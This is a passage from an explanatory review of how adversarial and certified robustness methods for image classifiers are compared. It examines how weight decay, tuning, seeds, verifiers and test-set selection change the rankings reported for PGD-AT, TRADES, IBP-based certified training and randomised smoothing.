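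The difference is only 0.2 points, or about 20 of the 10,000 test images, because the candidates were checkpoints from a single run. Neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same network, and the peak is several points higher than the end of training, so even 1,000 images are enough to find it. The test therefore supports the main finding that looking at the test set cannot explain a fall of 8.2 points.

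The check covers only one run of one method whose robust accuracy changed fairly smoothly during training, so it does not show that choosing on the test set is harmless in general. In another of their experiments, which added unlabelled images to the training data, robust accuracy varied by almost ten points even after training had settled. The best checkpoint scored 59.8%, while the last five epochs averaged 52.9%. When scores are that noisy, luck may explain much of the highest one, for the reasons given in the previous section.

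The check also doesn't cover choosing hyper-parameters. Rice and colleagues tried 13 versions of the learning-rate schedule for PGD-AT, and the best robust accuracy in each run ranged from 49.0% to 54.0% on the test set. Such configurations differ far more than neighbouring checkpoints do. Even 0.2 points can matter when two methods are close, as with the 0.15-point lead that Cho and colleagues reported over AWP. Rice and colleagues themselves end by urging researchers to use validation sets.

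### What 21 methods had used

Pang and colleagues noticed that early stopping could not explain why PGD-AT was now ahead of TRADES, because TRADES had also stopped early. Rice and colleagues' PGD-AT was also much more robust than Mądry and colleagues' original, even without early stopping.

They compared the code and found three differences. TRADES used a weight decay of 0.0002, while Rice and colleagues used 0.0005. The training attacks chose their random starting points differently. The third difference was in batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network. While building the attack, TRADES rescaled them using running averages from earlier batches ("eval mode"), and Rice and colleagues used the averages of the current batch ("train mode").

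To see how common such differences were, Pang and colleagues compiled the survey of 21 methods mentioned in the first section, taking some of the settings from the code. Nine methods used a weight decay of 0.0002, eight used 0.0005 and four used 0.0001. Initial learning rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.3 among the methods that used a fixed starting value. Only TRADES and Rice and colleagues' version of PGD-AT stopped training early.

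### Changing one setting at a time

Pang and colleagues started from a default PGD-AT configuration on CIFAR-10 and changed one setting at a time. Of the three differences they had found in the code, weight decay had the largest effect. On WRN-34-10, the wide 34-layer network that Zhang and colleagues had used, raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased robust accuracy under PGD-10 from 49.45% to 56.60%. Pang and colleagues' abstract gives this gap as "more than 7%". Under AutoAttack the gap is 5.8 points, as the table in the first section shows.

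They put the difference between the TRADES setup and Rice and colleagues' setup at about 5 points. Weight decay explains most of it. Moving from 0.0002 to 0.0005 raised PGD-10 accuracy by 4.5 points, and switching the batch-normalisation mode changed it by less than 0.6 on each of six architectures. (Eval mode did raise clean accuracy, by 0.9 to 1.9 points.)

With a smaller weight decay, the network learns faster at first and robust overfitting starts earlier. To test whether this timing explained the whole effect, Pang and colleagues cut the learning rate at epoch 40, just before overfitting began, for the two smaller weight decays. The networks reached the same clean accuracy as with a weight decay of 0.0005 but remained less robust, so a larger weight decay does more than postpone overfitting.

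Batch size seemed to matter almost as much, at least at first sight. The table gives PGD-10 accuracy with the learning rate fixed at 0.1, and again with the learning rate scaled in proportion to the batch size:

| Batch size | ResNet-18, fixed rate (%) | ResNet-18, scaled rate (%) | WRN-34-10, fixed rate (%) | WRN-34-10, scaled rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 51.31 | 52.48 | 54.69 | 54.86 |
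| 128 | 53.58 | 53.58 | 56.60 | 56.60 |
| 256 | 52.20 | 52.52 | 52.90 | 56.09 |
| 512 | 50.69 | 53.36 | 50.17 | 55.49 |

On the larger network, going from 128 to 512 images per batch lowered the score by 6.4 points at the fixed learning rate and by only 1.1 at the scaled rate. (The two rates are the same at 128.) Most of the apparent effect of batch size came from a learning rate that didn't suit the larger batches.

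Label smoothing had a smaller effect. It replaces a label such as "100% cat" with one that gives the other classes a small share of the probability. The next table shows its effect on both networks:

| Amount of smoothing | ResNet-18, PGD-10 (%) | ResNet-18, AutoAttack (%) | WRN-34-10, PGD-10 (%) | WRN-34-10, AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.58 | 48.51 | 56.60 | 52.19 |
| 0.1 | 54.04 | 48.76 | 56.88 | 52.74 |
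| 0.2 | 54.22 | 49.20 | 57.31 | 53.00 |
| 0.3 | 54.34 | 49.24 | 57.55 | 52.70 |
| 0.4 | 54.13 | 48.83 | 57.63 | 52.71 |

The best amounts of smoothing gained 0.7 and 0.8 points under AutoAttack. Picking the best of several amounts inflates these figures slightly, but every amount beat no smoothing on both networks, by about half a point on average, so the benefit is probably real. On the larger network, someone tuning with PGD-10 would choose 0.4, which scores 0.3 points below the best amount under AutoAttack, the stronger attack.

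### TRADES with a new weight decay

Pang and colleagues then retrained TRADES with the larger weight decay. They report an improvement of about 4 points under AutoAttack, but only the larger of their two networks, WRN-34-20, improved by that much, from 50.59% to 54.39% robust accuracy. On WRN-34-10, the gain was 2.3 points at an epsilon of 8/255 and 2.8 points at 0.031, the slightly smaller limit used in the original TRADES paper.

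Even the smaller gain was enough to return TRADES, a defence from 2019, to the top of the AutoAttack leaderboard for models trained without extra data. The gain came from changing one setting unrelated to the method's central idea. The retrained WRN-34-20 beat the previous best entry, which stood at 53.74%. The smaller network also came out just ahead, averaging 53.94% over five seeds with a spread of 0.10.

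The improvement is smaller when measured against the original network. At an epsilon of 0.031, Zhang and colleagues' released network scores 53.08%. Pang and colleagues' own TRADES run with the old weight decay reached 51.85%, and their five runs with the new value averaged 54.28%. The gain is therefore 2.4 points over their own run but 1.2 points over the released network.

### The second reversal

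At about the same time, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, trained more than 150 robust networks and again found TRADES ahead of plain adversarial training. They used a weight decay of 0.0005 for both methods. They trained two networks for each configuration and used 1,024 validation images to choose each network's best checkpoint and then the better of the two networks. They tested that network only after this selection, using parts of AutoAttack and another strong attack.

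| CIFAR-10 | PGD-AT, clean (%) | PGD-AT, robust (%) | TRADES, clean (%) | TRADES, robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without extra images | 84.85 ± 1.20 | 50.80 ± 0.23 | 82.74 | 51.91 |
| With extra unlabelled images | 90.93 ± 0.25 | 58.41 ± 0.25 | 88.36 | 59.45 |

The PGD-AT figures are means and spreads over ten runs. TRADES led by 1.11 points in the first row and 1.04 in the second, more than four times the baseline's spread. If the TRADES score is the better of two runs, that selection would raise it by at most 0.13 points on average, given a spread of 0.23, so seed noise is too small to explain the lead. Gowal and colleagues explicitly said that their result contradicted Rice and colleagues' conclusion.

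### How the order could flip twice

In the slides for a talk about their paper, Pang and colleagues say that nobody was wrong, and they list the weight decay each paper used for each method. Zhang and colleagues used 0.0002 for both PGD-AT and TRADES. Rice and colleagues trained PGD-AT at 0.0005 but left TRADES at 0.0002, the value in its released code. Gowal and colleagues used 0.0005 for both.

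Pang and colleagues report results for all four networks needed to check this. The table pairs them in the same way, using WRN-34-10, AutoAttack, an epsilon of 8/255, and the batch-normalisation mode that each method's code originally used.

| Weight decays as in | PGD-AT | TRADES | PGD-AT robust (%) | TRADES robust (%) | Lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 48.72 | 51.54 | TRADES, 2.82 |
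| Rice and colleagues | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 52.19 | 51.54 | PGD-AT, 0.65 |
| Gowal and colleagues | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 52.19 | 53.80 | TRADES, 1.61 |

Changing only the weight decay reproduces both reversals. PGD-AT's lead in the middle row is small, but it grows to 2.0 points under PGD-10, which is closer to the attack Rice and colleagues used. They measured a lead of 1.8 points.

Weight decay explains why TRADES beat plain adversarial training (PGD-AT) in 2019, but not by how much. When both methods use a weight decay of 0.0002 and are compared at their best checkpoints, TRADES leads by 2.5 points under PGD-10, far less than the 9.57 points that Zhang and colleagues reported. Early stopping probably accounts for most of the remaining difference, since their TRADES network used it and Mądry and colleagues' recipe did not. Rice and colleagues were right that much of the 2019 gain came from early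 stopping. But they had also given PGD-AT a better weight decay, so they went too far in treating the two methods as equal.

Each paper correctly reported how particular networks scored. The disagreement arose when people read those scores as a ranking of the methods. Rice and colleagues tried several weight decays for PGD-AT, which might have exposed the problem, but the smallest was 0.0005, so they could not see how much lower a network scores at 0.0002.

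### What the same settings for both methods leave open

Pang and colleagues' experiments show that robustness is sensitive to ordinary settings. They don't show how well each method performs at its own best settings, because changing one setting at a time leaves the others at values chosen for the starting configuration. Without the scaled columns in the batch-size table, for example, a reader would conclude that large batches are bad for robustness. The same problem may affect their test of Adam, a different rule for updating the weights. Adam lost 4.5 points under AutoAttack on ResNet-18, but they tried it at only one learning rate.

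A change in a shared setting can also help one method more than another. Pang and colleagues raised the weight decay for two faster methods as well. FreeAT saves time by reusing each gradient computation for both the attack and the weight update, and FastAT uses a single-step attack. These are the AutoAttack results for all four methods on WRN-34-10, with train-mode batch normalisation:

| Method | Weight decay 0.0002 (%) | Weight decay 0.0005 (%) | Gain (points) |
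|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 48.72 | 52.19 | 3.47 |
| TRADES | 50.94 | 53.83 | 2.89 |
| FreeAT | 44.24 | 45.66 | 1.42 |
| FastAT | 42.99 | 44.06 | 1.07 |

When both methods use the same weight decay, PGD-AT leads FreeAT by 4.5 points at one value and by 6.5 at the other. Matching the settings is therefore not enough to make the size of a lead meaningful. The four methods rank in the same order at both values, but methods with closer scores could easily swap places.

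The choice of checkpoint also matters. Pang and colleagues reported the one with the best PGD-10 accuracy, and although they mention validation sets as an option, they do not say which images they used. If they used the test images, their PGD-10 scores are too high, though probably only slightly, judging from Rice and colleagues' check. More seriously, PGD-10 can miss a loss of robustness that a stronger attack finds. When Pang and colleagues let the training attack stop early, PGD-10 accuracy on ResNet-18 fell by 0.4 points in one version, while AutoAttack accuracy fell by 2.5. A method that is especially good at resisting PGD-10 could therefore have its checkpoint chosen for that resistance rather than for robustness in general. Running AutoAttack on the chosen checkpoint is a stricter test, but it cannot correct the choice if a better checkpoint was not saved.

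Gowal and colleagues went a step further and tuned settings closer to the core of each method. They trained PGD-AT with a larger epsilon than the one used for testing. At 9.6/255 its robust accuracy reached 51.81%, only 0.10 points below TRADES, and its clean accuracy was 0.9 points higher than that of TRADES. One extra setting had removed the lead, at least without extra training images. (With them, TRADES stayed 0.7 points ahead.)

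But TRADES could also be improved. When its training attack maximised the ordinary classification loss instead of the KL divergence, robust accuracy rose to 52.76%, nearly a point above the tuned PGD-AT. With extra training images, the same change made TRADES slightly worse. Gowal and colleagues also found that averaging PGD-AT's weights over the course of training raised robust accuracy by 1.41 points, more than switching to TRADES did. An improvement to one method can change the ranking until the other method gets similar tuning.

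The ranking also depends on how much clean accuracy matters. When Pang and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0005 and the same batch-normalisation mode for both methods, TRADES had 1.6 to 1.9 points more robust accuracy than PGD-AT but 1.9 to 2.0 points less clean accuracy. If the two accuracies were weighted equally, as Mendes and colleagues did for tuning, PGD-AT would be level or slightly ahead. Equal weighting favours PGD-AT more clearly in Gowal and colleagues' runs without extra images, although its clean accuracy varied a lot between runs.

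The 2020 results therefore put TRADES one to two points ahead in robust accuracy when both methods use a weight decay of 0.0005 and stop early. That lead is much smaller than the one from 2019, and it comes with lower clean accuracy. None of these four papers gave both methods an equal search over weight decay, learning rate and training epsilon, with β added for TRADES, so it remains unclear which is better when fully tuned. The question still matters because PGD-AT was still a baseline in 2026, for example in Pan and Yao's comparison.

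## Certified training after every method was retuned

Certified training aims to produce networks whose robustness a program can prove. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) tried to give six certified training methods the equal tuning that the TRADES comparisons lacked. They put the methods into one code base, retuned each one and compared the results with those in the original papers. Most methods did better than originally reported. Some of the newer methods' leads almost disappeared, while others hardly changed.

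### Proving robustness with intervals

A verifier proves that a network's answer is safe by showing that the correct class scores higher than every other class under every allowed change to the input. The correct class's score minus another class's score is called the margin. Interval bound propagation (IBP) quickly finds a lower limit on the margin. It starts from the range of values each pixel can take and works out the range of each neuron, one layer at a time.

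Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which can each lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Two neurons feed into the margin:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\qquad \text{margin}=3-h_1-h_2 .$$

The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 2, and so does h₂. IBP's lower bound on the margin is therefore 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, and the proof fails. But h₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ = 1, and h₂ reaches 2 only when x₂ = −1, so they can't both be 2 at once, and the true minimum margin is 1. The network is robust here, but IBP can't prove it because it bounds the two neurons independently. In a deep network, these errors build up from layer to layer.

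More precise verifiers track how neurons vary together and split a hard problem into easier cases. They can take a very long time, so researchers set a time limit for each image. Certified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier and its time limit as well as the network.

IBP is also a training method. It computes the loss from the lower limit on the margin, so the network learns weights that keep the intervals tight. These networks are easy to verify but lose a lot of clean accuracy. A variant called CROWN-IBP uses tighter bounds for the final layer. Later papers take their baseline version of IBP from *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021), which added a new way of setting the initial weights, batch normalisation throughout the network and extra penalties early in training.

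### Looser bounds and the settings they add

Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) introduced SABR in *Certified Training*. SABR applies IBP to a smaller box. It first uses an attack to search for the worst input, then propagates a box of radius λ times epsilon around the point it finds, shifting the box if necessary to keep it inside the allowed region.

Suppose that in the example the attack finds x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. The box then runs from 1 − 2λ to 1 in x₁ and from −λ to λ in x₂. Neither neuron can exceed 1 + λ, so the lower limit on the margin is 3 − 2(1 + λ) = 1 − 2λ. With λ = 1 this is IBP's −1, and as λ approaches 0 it approaches 1, the margin at the attacked point. When λ is below 1, the box leaves out part of the region, so the limit is not a guarantee for the whole region and a verifier has to check the network after training.

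MTL-IBP, one of several methods that De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, proposed, mixes two losses:

$$(1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{IBP}} .$$

With two classes, the usual loss at margin m is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). In the example, the loss is 0.31 for the attack and 1.31 for IBP, so with α = 0.01 the network trains on a loss of 0.32.

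*TAPS* (2023) splits the network in two, using IBP for the first part and a PGD attack inside the second. IBP overstates the worst case and the attack understates it, so the errors partly cancel. STAPS combines TAPS with SABR's small box.

Each method brings its own hyper-parameters:

| Method | Settings it adds to IBP |
|---|---|
| SABR | Box size λ; on one test, a factor that shrinks the neurons' ranges |
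| TAPS | Where to split the network; how strongly to scale a gradient |
| STAPS | The settings of both SABR and TAPS |
| MTL-IBP | The weight α; on one test, a larger epsilon for the attack |

SABR with λ = 1 and MTL-IBP with α = 1 both reduce to IBP, so with a wide enough search neither method can do worse than IBP, apart from noise. Any lead they have comes from tuning a setting that IBP holds fixed.

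### Faults in the published comparisons

Training and certifying a rival method takes a lot of computation, so most papers copied its score from an earlier paper. Mao and colleagues object that those scores were often computed with different verifiers and time limits.

An appendix by Müller and colleagues shows how much the choice of verifier can affect a comparison. In their main results on CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 2/255, SABR has a certified accuracy of 62.84% and CROWN-IBP has 53.97%. They certified SABR with MN-BaB, a precise verifier, but the CROWN-IBP figure came from simple interval bounds. When they ran MN-BaB on a published CROWN-IBP network, the network's certified accuracy was 58.19%, which roughly halved SABR's lead. At 8/255, the same change raised an IBP network's certified accuracy from 34.97% to 35.30%, level with SABR's, although its clean accuracy was still 3 points lower.

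Mao and colleagues certified their own retrained networks in three ways. These are the results for four of the methods on CIFAR-10 at 2/255:

| Method | Interval bounds (%) | CROWN-IBP bounds (%) | MN-BaB (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22 | 54.57 | 55.99 |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92 | 54.86 | 57.11 |
| SABR | 12.12 | 44.79 | 63.61 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62 | 23.31 | 64.41 |

MTL-IBP looks useless when networks are verified with interval bounds, but it is the best of the four methods when they are verified with MN-BaB. The newer methods are only worth using with a precise verifier, so a fair comparison needs to use the same verifier for the older ones.

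Mao and colleagues also found that networks trained with the published settings often overfitted. They say that earlier researchers systematically under-tuned their methods, tuning only enough to beat the baselines. They give no evidence about motives, and the computing time each trial takes could explain the under-tuning just as well.

They also found errors in how several code bases handled batch normalisation. When a batch was too large to process at once, some code computed the averages separately for each piece. Other code changed the averages between the attack and the update. Readers could find these errors only by reading the code.

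Finally, they say that the original papers trained each network with three seeds and reported only the best result. For three runs, this adds about 0.85 of the seed spread on average. It doesn't seem to be true of every paper, though. De Palma and colleagues repeated one test three more times for CC-IBP, a close relative of MTL-IBP that mixes margins instead of losses. The certified accuracy in their main results is 35.27%, although one of the four runs reached 35.34%. (Mao and colleagues suspect similarly unfair comparisons in randomised smoothing, the subject of the next section.)

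### One code base and unequal searches

Mao and colleagues trained the same seven-layer network with each of the six methods, using the same initialisation and one fixed seed. They certified every network with the same combination of verifiers, ending with MN-BaB, and allowed 1,000 seconds per image. They tested on MNIST at epsilons of 0.1 and 0.3, CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 8/255, and TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, at 1/255.

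All methods shared a search over two settings. One is the weight on an L1 penalty, which discourages large network weights, and the other is the balance between the clean loss and the robust loss. Mao and colleagues list six values for the first and four for the second, which makes 24 combinations. MTL-IBP has three values of α as well, and TAPS and STAPS have six gradient scales. CIFAR-10 at 2/255 has a seventh L1 weight and three values for the training epsilon. Multiplying these gives the size of each nominal grid:

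| Method | CIFAR-10 at 2/255 | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| IBP, CROWN-IBP | 84 | 24 |
| SABR | 84 for each λ tried | 24 for each λ tried |
| TAPS | 504 | 144 |
| STAPS | 504 for each λ tried | 144 for each λ tried |
| MTL-IBP | 252 | 72 |

They almost certainly didn't run all of these. They say they used human knowledge to narrow the search but don't give the number of trials. One MTL-IBP network on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 10 hours to train and another 75 to certify, so its full grid would take one GPU nearly two and a half years. The printed ranges also omit some of the values chosen for CIFAR-10. These include the L1 weight of zero used for every certified method at 8/255 and the gradient scale of 5 used for TAPS and STAPS at 2/255.

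If the actual searches were roughly in proportion to these grids, the newer methods had larger tuning budgets than IBP, which makes any shrinking of their leads more convincing. MTL-IBP may also have benefited from weight averaging. Mao and colleagues averaged the weights over the course of training for methods that, like MTL-IBP, provide no score for choosing a checkpoint, and such averaging had helped PGD-AT in Gowal and colleagues' experiments.

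For SABR, however, Mao and colleagues searched narrowly over λ, the setting that mattered most. They mostly kept it at the value from earlier papers, raising it in steps of 0.1 when the verifier failed on many images that had survived the attacks. They don't mention lowering it in their description of the search, although they did plot the effect of varying λ on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

### Leads that shrank and leads that lasted

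Retuning raised certified accuracy in 26 of the 30 combinations of method and test. The table gives the original figure followed by the retuned one, in per cent, for the four harder tests:

| Method | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 93.10 → 93.80 | 52.85 → 55.99 | 34.97 → 35.28 | 17.87 → 19.82 |
| CROWN-IBP | 92.98 → 93.90 | 53.97 → 57.11 | 33.38 → 32.59 | 17.93 → 22.14 |
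| SABR | 93.40 → 93.68 | 62.84 → 63.61 | 35.13 → 35.34 | 20.46 → 20.96 |
| TAPS | 93.62 → 93.95 | 61.56 → 61.27 | 35.10 → 35.25 | 20.82 → 21.58 |
| STAPS | 93.51 → 93.64 | 62.98 → 64.21 | 34.65 → 35.11 | 22.16 → 22.31 |
| MTL-IBP | 93.62 → 93.90 | 63.24 → 64.41 | 35.44 → 35.41 | 26.09 → 27.73 |

On MNIST at 0.3, the best of the newer methods originally led IBP by 0.52 points. Mao and colleagues express this lead as a relative reduction in certified error, the share of images not certified: 6.90/6.38 − 1 = 8.15%. After retuning, the lead is 0.15 points, or 15 of the 10,000 test images, and the relative reduction is 6.20/6.05 − 1 = 2.48%. Retuned IBP beats every method's original score in this setting.

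IBP also beats retuned SABR, which should not happen, because SABR becomes IBP when λ = 1. The chosen λ for SABR on this test was 0.8. Using λ = 1 with IBP's other settings would have matched IBP's result, so SABR ranks second to last because of the search rather than the method.

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, by contrast, retuning only shrinks MTL-IBP's lead over IBP from 10.4 points to 8.4, so poor tuning of the baseline wasn't the main reason for that lead. MTL-IBP also has 11 points more clean accuracy (78.82% against 67.49%).

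Some methods gained certified accuracy on this test but lost clean accuracy. Mao and colleagues chose settings for certified accuracy and treated clean accuracy as secondary. CROWN-IBP gained 3.1 points of certified accuracy but lost 3.9 points of clean accuracy. SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP also lost more clean accuracy than they gained in certified accuracy. The old CROWN-IBP network that Müller and colleagues re-certified was better than the retuned one on both measures, with 71.27% clean and 58.19% certified accuracy. The two networks may differ in architecture, but the higher CROWN-IBP figure in the table is no evidence that tuning helped. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) draws on multi-objective hyper-parameter optimisation, which looks for the best trade-offs between several scores instead of a single best setting.

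On TinyImageNet, CROWN-IBP gained the most of any baseline, rising from 17.93% to 22.14% and overtaking both SABR and TAPS. In the original papers, its result was nearly three points worse than either of theirs.

But SABR's low score on this test is probably due to its search range. De Palma and colleagues had already retuned it, with a λ of 0.01 where Müller and colleagues had used 0.4, and with a stronger L1 penalty:

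| SABR on TinyImageNet | λ | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | 0.4 | 28.85 | 20.46 |
| Mao and colleagues | 0.4 | 30.58 | 20.96 |
| De Palma and colleagues | 0.01 | 38.68 | 25.85 |

MTL-IBP leads SABR by 6.8 points in the results of Mao and colleagues, but by 0.2 in those of De Palma and colleagues. De Palma and colleagues conclude that the exact form of the loss matters little, provided that one setting can vary it all the way from the attack loss to the IBP loss and someone tunes that setting carefully. Their TinyImageNet results support this conclusion, with all four of their methods of this kind reaching certified accuracies between 25.85% and 26.39%. The benchmark's ranking of SABR below CROWN-IBP holds only for the larger values of λ.

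### Better code, a better verifier or better tuning

The benchmark changed several things at once, so a higher score doesn't show which change helped. Mao and colleagues separated the effects for one result, IBP on MNIST at 0.3. The original score was 93.10%. The same settings in their code gave 93.18%, and their tuned settings gave 93.80%. Tuning therefore contributed 0.62 of the 0.70 points. (The original figure was the best of three seeds, by their account, and theirs came from one, so the 0.08 may understate the effect of the new code.)

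They rightly say that a full decomposition is impossible, because the tuned settings can't always be moved back into the old code. Some of those settings give the clean loss some weight, which the old code couldn't do properly before they corrected its batch normalisation. But the old settings can be moved into the new code, as they did for IBP. Repeating that for the other 29 results would have shown how much each one gained before any tuning.

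In their other experiments, IBP scored 93.56% on this test without an L1 penalty and 93.82% with the best one. That leaves roughly 0.4 points of the tuning gain due to some other setting. The training epsilon is a likely candidate, because according to De Palma and colleagues, the 2021 baseline used 0.4 for this test, while Mao and colleagues used 0.3. A smaller training epsilon would also fit the rise in clean accuracy from 97.67% to 98.54%.

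For IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, more than half of the improvement comes from the verifier. The original result, certified with interval bounds, was 52.85%, and the retuned network reaches 54.22% with the same bounds. Better training therefore added 1.4 points, and switching the verifier to MN-BaB added another 1.8.

Mao and colleagues also compared their code with that of De Palma and colleagues on a smaller network, using the same settings in both. IBP scored 92.88% in their code and 81.81% in the other, while MTL-IBP scored 92.49% and 91.45%. They present this as evidence that their implementation is better, but they had tuned the settings in their own code. The 11-point gap for IBP may be due more to settings that didn't suit the other code than to the quality of either implementation.

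### The benchmark's headline scores against other seeds

The retuned figures above all come from one fixed seed. Mao and colleagues also trained each method with three seeds and reported the means and spreads in an appendix:

| Method | MNIST, 0.3 (%) | CIFAR-10, 2/255 (%) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 (%) | TinyImageNet, 1/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 93.82 ± 0.10 | 55.32 ± 0.68 | 34.99 ± 0.28 | 19.87 ± 0.19 |
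| CROWN-IBP | 93.84 ± 0.12 | 56.69 ± 0.58 | 32.49 ± 0.18 | 21.69 ± 0.42 |
| SABR | 93.64 ± 0.06 | 63.62 ± 0.22 | 34.97 ± 0.62 | 21.14 ± 0.20 |
| TAPS | 93.90 ± 0.11 | 61.37 ± 0.09 | 34.89 ± 0.40 | 21.54 ± 0.22 |
| STAPS | 93.60 ± 0.05 | 63.96 ± 0.27 | 35.32 ± 0.25 | 22.03 ± 0.25 |
| MTL-IBP | 93.82 ± 0.21 | 64.00 ± 0.37 | 35.23 ± 0.18 | 27.49 ± 0.21 |

With the fixed seed, 23 of the 30 headline scores are higher than the mean, and the average difference over all 30 is 0.13 points. If each score were equally likely to fall above or below the mean, the chance of 23 or more being higher would be less than 1 in 300. This probably happened because Mao and colleagues used the same seed throughout their experiments, so the configurations they selected were partly the ones that happened to do well with it.

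The real gap is probably a little larger, because each three-run mean seems to include the headline run. No number in a set of three can lie more than 1.155 standard deviations from the set's mean. All 60 headline figures, clean and certified, are within that limit, whereas a figure from a separate fourth run would exceed it about 42% of the time. The headline scores are about 0.20 points higher than those from the other two seeds alone.

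This error is small and doesn't threaten the large differences. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP's mean lead over IBP is 8.7 points, slightly larger than in the headline results. But the error does change some close comparisons. TAPS's lead over IBP on MNIST at 0.3 falls from 0.15 points to 0.08. On TinyImageNet, CROWN-IBP's lead over TAPS falls from 0.56 points to 0.15, with a standard error of about 0.27, so three seeds aren't enough to tell which is better.

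On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, no method is clearly ahead of IBP in certified accuracy. STAPS is 0.33 points higher, with a standard error of 0.22, and MTL-IBP is 0.24 points higher, with a standard error of 0.19. SABR and TAPS have slightly lower means than IBP. Only CROWN-IBP differs clearly from IBP, and it is 2.5 points worse. The newer methods do better than IBP in clean accuracy, where MTL-IBP averages 53.72% and IBP 48.74%.

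The choice of test images adds uncertainty. Mao and colleagues counted how many of the six networks certified each image. By those counts, two networks disagree on an average of 11% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, close to the 10% assumed in an earlier section. This makes the standard error of the difference in certified accuracy between two networks 0.33 points, which is more than the gap between MTL-IBP and IBP on that test. On MNIST at 0.3, the networks disagree on only 1.6% of images, and the standard error is 0.13 points.

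Across all 30 combinations, the spread over seeds is between 0.03 and 0.68 points. These methods are far more stable than the ten ordinarily trained networks that Le and Cao studied, whose spreads reached 28.9 points on MNIST. With certified training, gains of 2 to 10 points, like those in the 11 papers they criticised, are therefore unlikely to be seed noise. If a gain of that size doesn't come from the method itself, differences in verifiers or tuning are a more plausible explanation.

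### Tuning on the test images

Training with new seeds can't remove the luck that comes from choosing settings on the test images, because every network is tested on those same images. De Palma and colleagues say that in their main comparison they "directly tune on the evaluation sets", which they say seems to be standard practice in the field. Those sets are the test images for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and the official validation images for TinyImageNet, whose test labels aren't public.

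Mao and colleagues say they trained on the training set and certified on the "validation set", as earlier papers had done. They also compared training and validation performance to choose the L1 penalty. They describe no separate images for tuning, so they probably tuned on the same images they used for the final scores.

De Palma and colleagues checked how much this mattered for one setting. They held back a fifth of CIFAR-10's training images, trained on the rest with five values of α, and chose the value with the lowest sum of clean loss and verified loss. They then retrained with that value on the whole training set and measured the result on the test images:

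| CIFAR-10 test and method | α tuned on test images | Clean / certified (%) | α tuned on held-out images | Clean / certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, CC-IBP | 0.01 | 80.09 / 63.78 | 0.01 | 79.95 / 63.70 |
| 2/255, MTL-IBP | 0.004 | 80.11 / 63.24 | 0.007 | 79.26 / 63.33 |
| 8/255, CC-IBP | 0.5 | 53.71 / 35.27 | 0.5 | 53.62 / 35.11 |
| 8/255, MTL-IBP | 0.5 | 53.35 / 35.44 | 0.3 | 57.15 / 33.84 |

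For CC-IBP, both searches found the same α, so tuning on the test images gave no advantage. The small differences in results come from new runs and a shorter time limit for the verifier. MTL-IBP at 8/255 lost 1.6 points of certified accuracy but gained 3.8 points of clean accuracy. This looks like the effect of a selection rule that gives weight to both losses, rather than a sign that the earlier result was lucky.

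The check is reassuring about α but covers little else, because De Palma and colleagues kept the other settings, including the L1 penalty, from their earlier tuning on the test images. They also tried only five values of α for each test. Mao and colleagues searched over more settings at once and ran no such check. Tuning on the test images is very unlikely to explain an eight-point lead, but it could easily account for the 0.08-point gap between TAPS and IBP on MNIST.

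## Randomised smoothing and trade-off weights, where one curve comes from many models

The verifiers in the last section must track every neuron, which limits them to fairly small networks. Randomised smoothing works with a network of any size, but its guarantee holds only with high probability. Its main setting is the noise level, and different levels suit attacks of different sizes. Researchers can therefore train many networks and report whichever does best at each attack size, so that one row of a table describes several networks. Adversarial training has a similar problem with settings that trade clean accuracy for robust accuracy.

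### How smoothing certifies a radius

Smoothing classifies an image by making many copies of it, adding random Gaussian noise to each, running an ordinary classifier (the base network) on every copy and returning the most common answer. The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel value, where pixel values range from 0 to 1. (An earlier section used σ for the spread between runs.) The base network usually trains on noisy images too.

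Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change the majority answer can withstand. They measured changes by the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. A radius of 1 allows an attacker to change one pixel by 255 steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. If the most common answer has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B, no change smaller than

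$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the majority answer. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the function Φ defined earlier. Many papers replace p_B with the largest value it could have, 1 − p_A, which simplifies the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The proof is easiest to picture with two classes. The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and an attacker who moves the image moves the whole cloud. Among base networks that classify a share p_A of the original cloud correctly, the one that fails after the smallest move has a flat boundary at right angles to that move. This boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from the cloud's centre, and the majority changes only when the centre crosses it.

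The simplified formula can understate a network's robustness. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that this formula certifies nothing when p_A is at most one half, although the full formula sometimes still gives a positive radius. With p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.20, for example, the full formula gives a radius of 0.36σ. Two papers that use different formulas can therefore report different scores for the same network.

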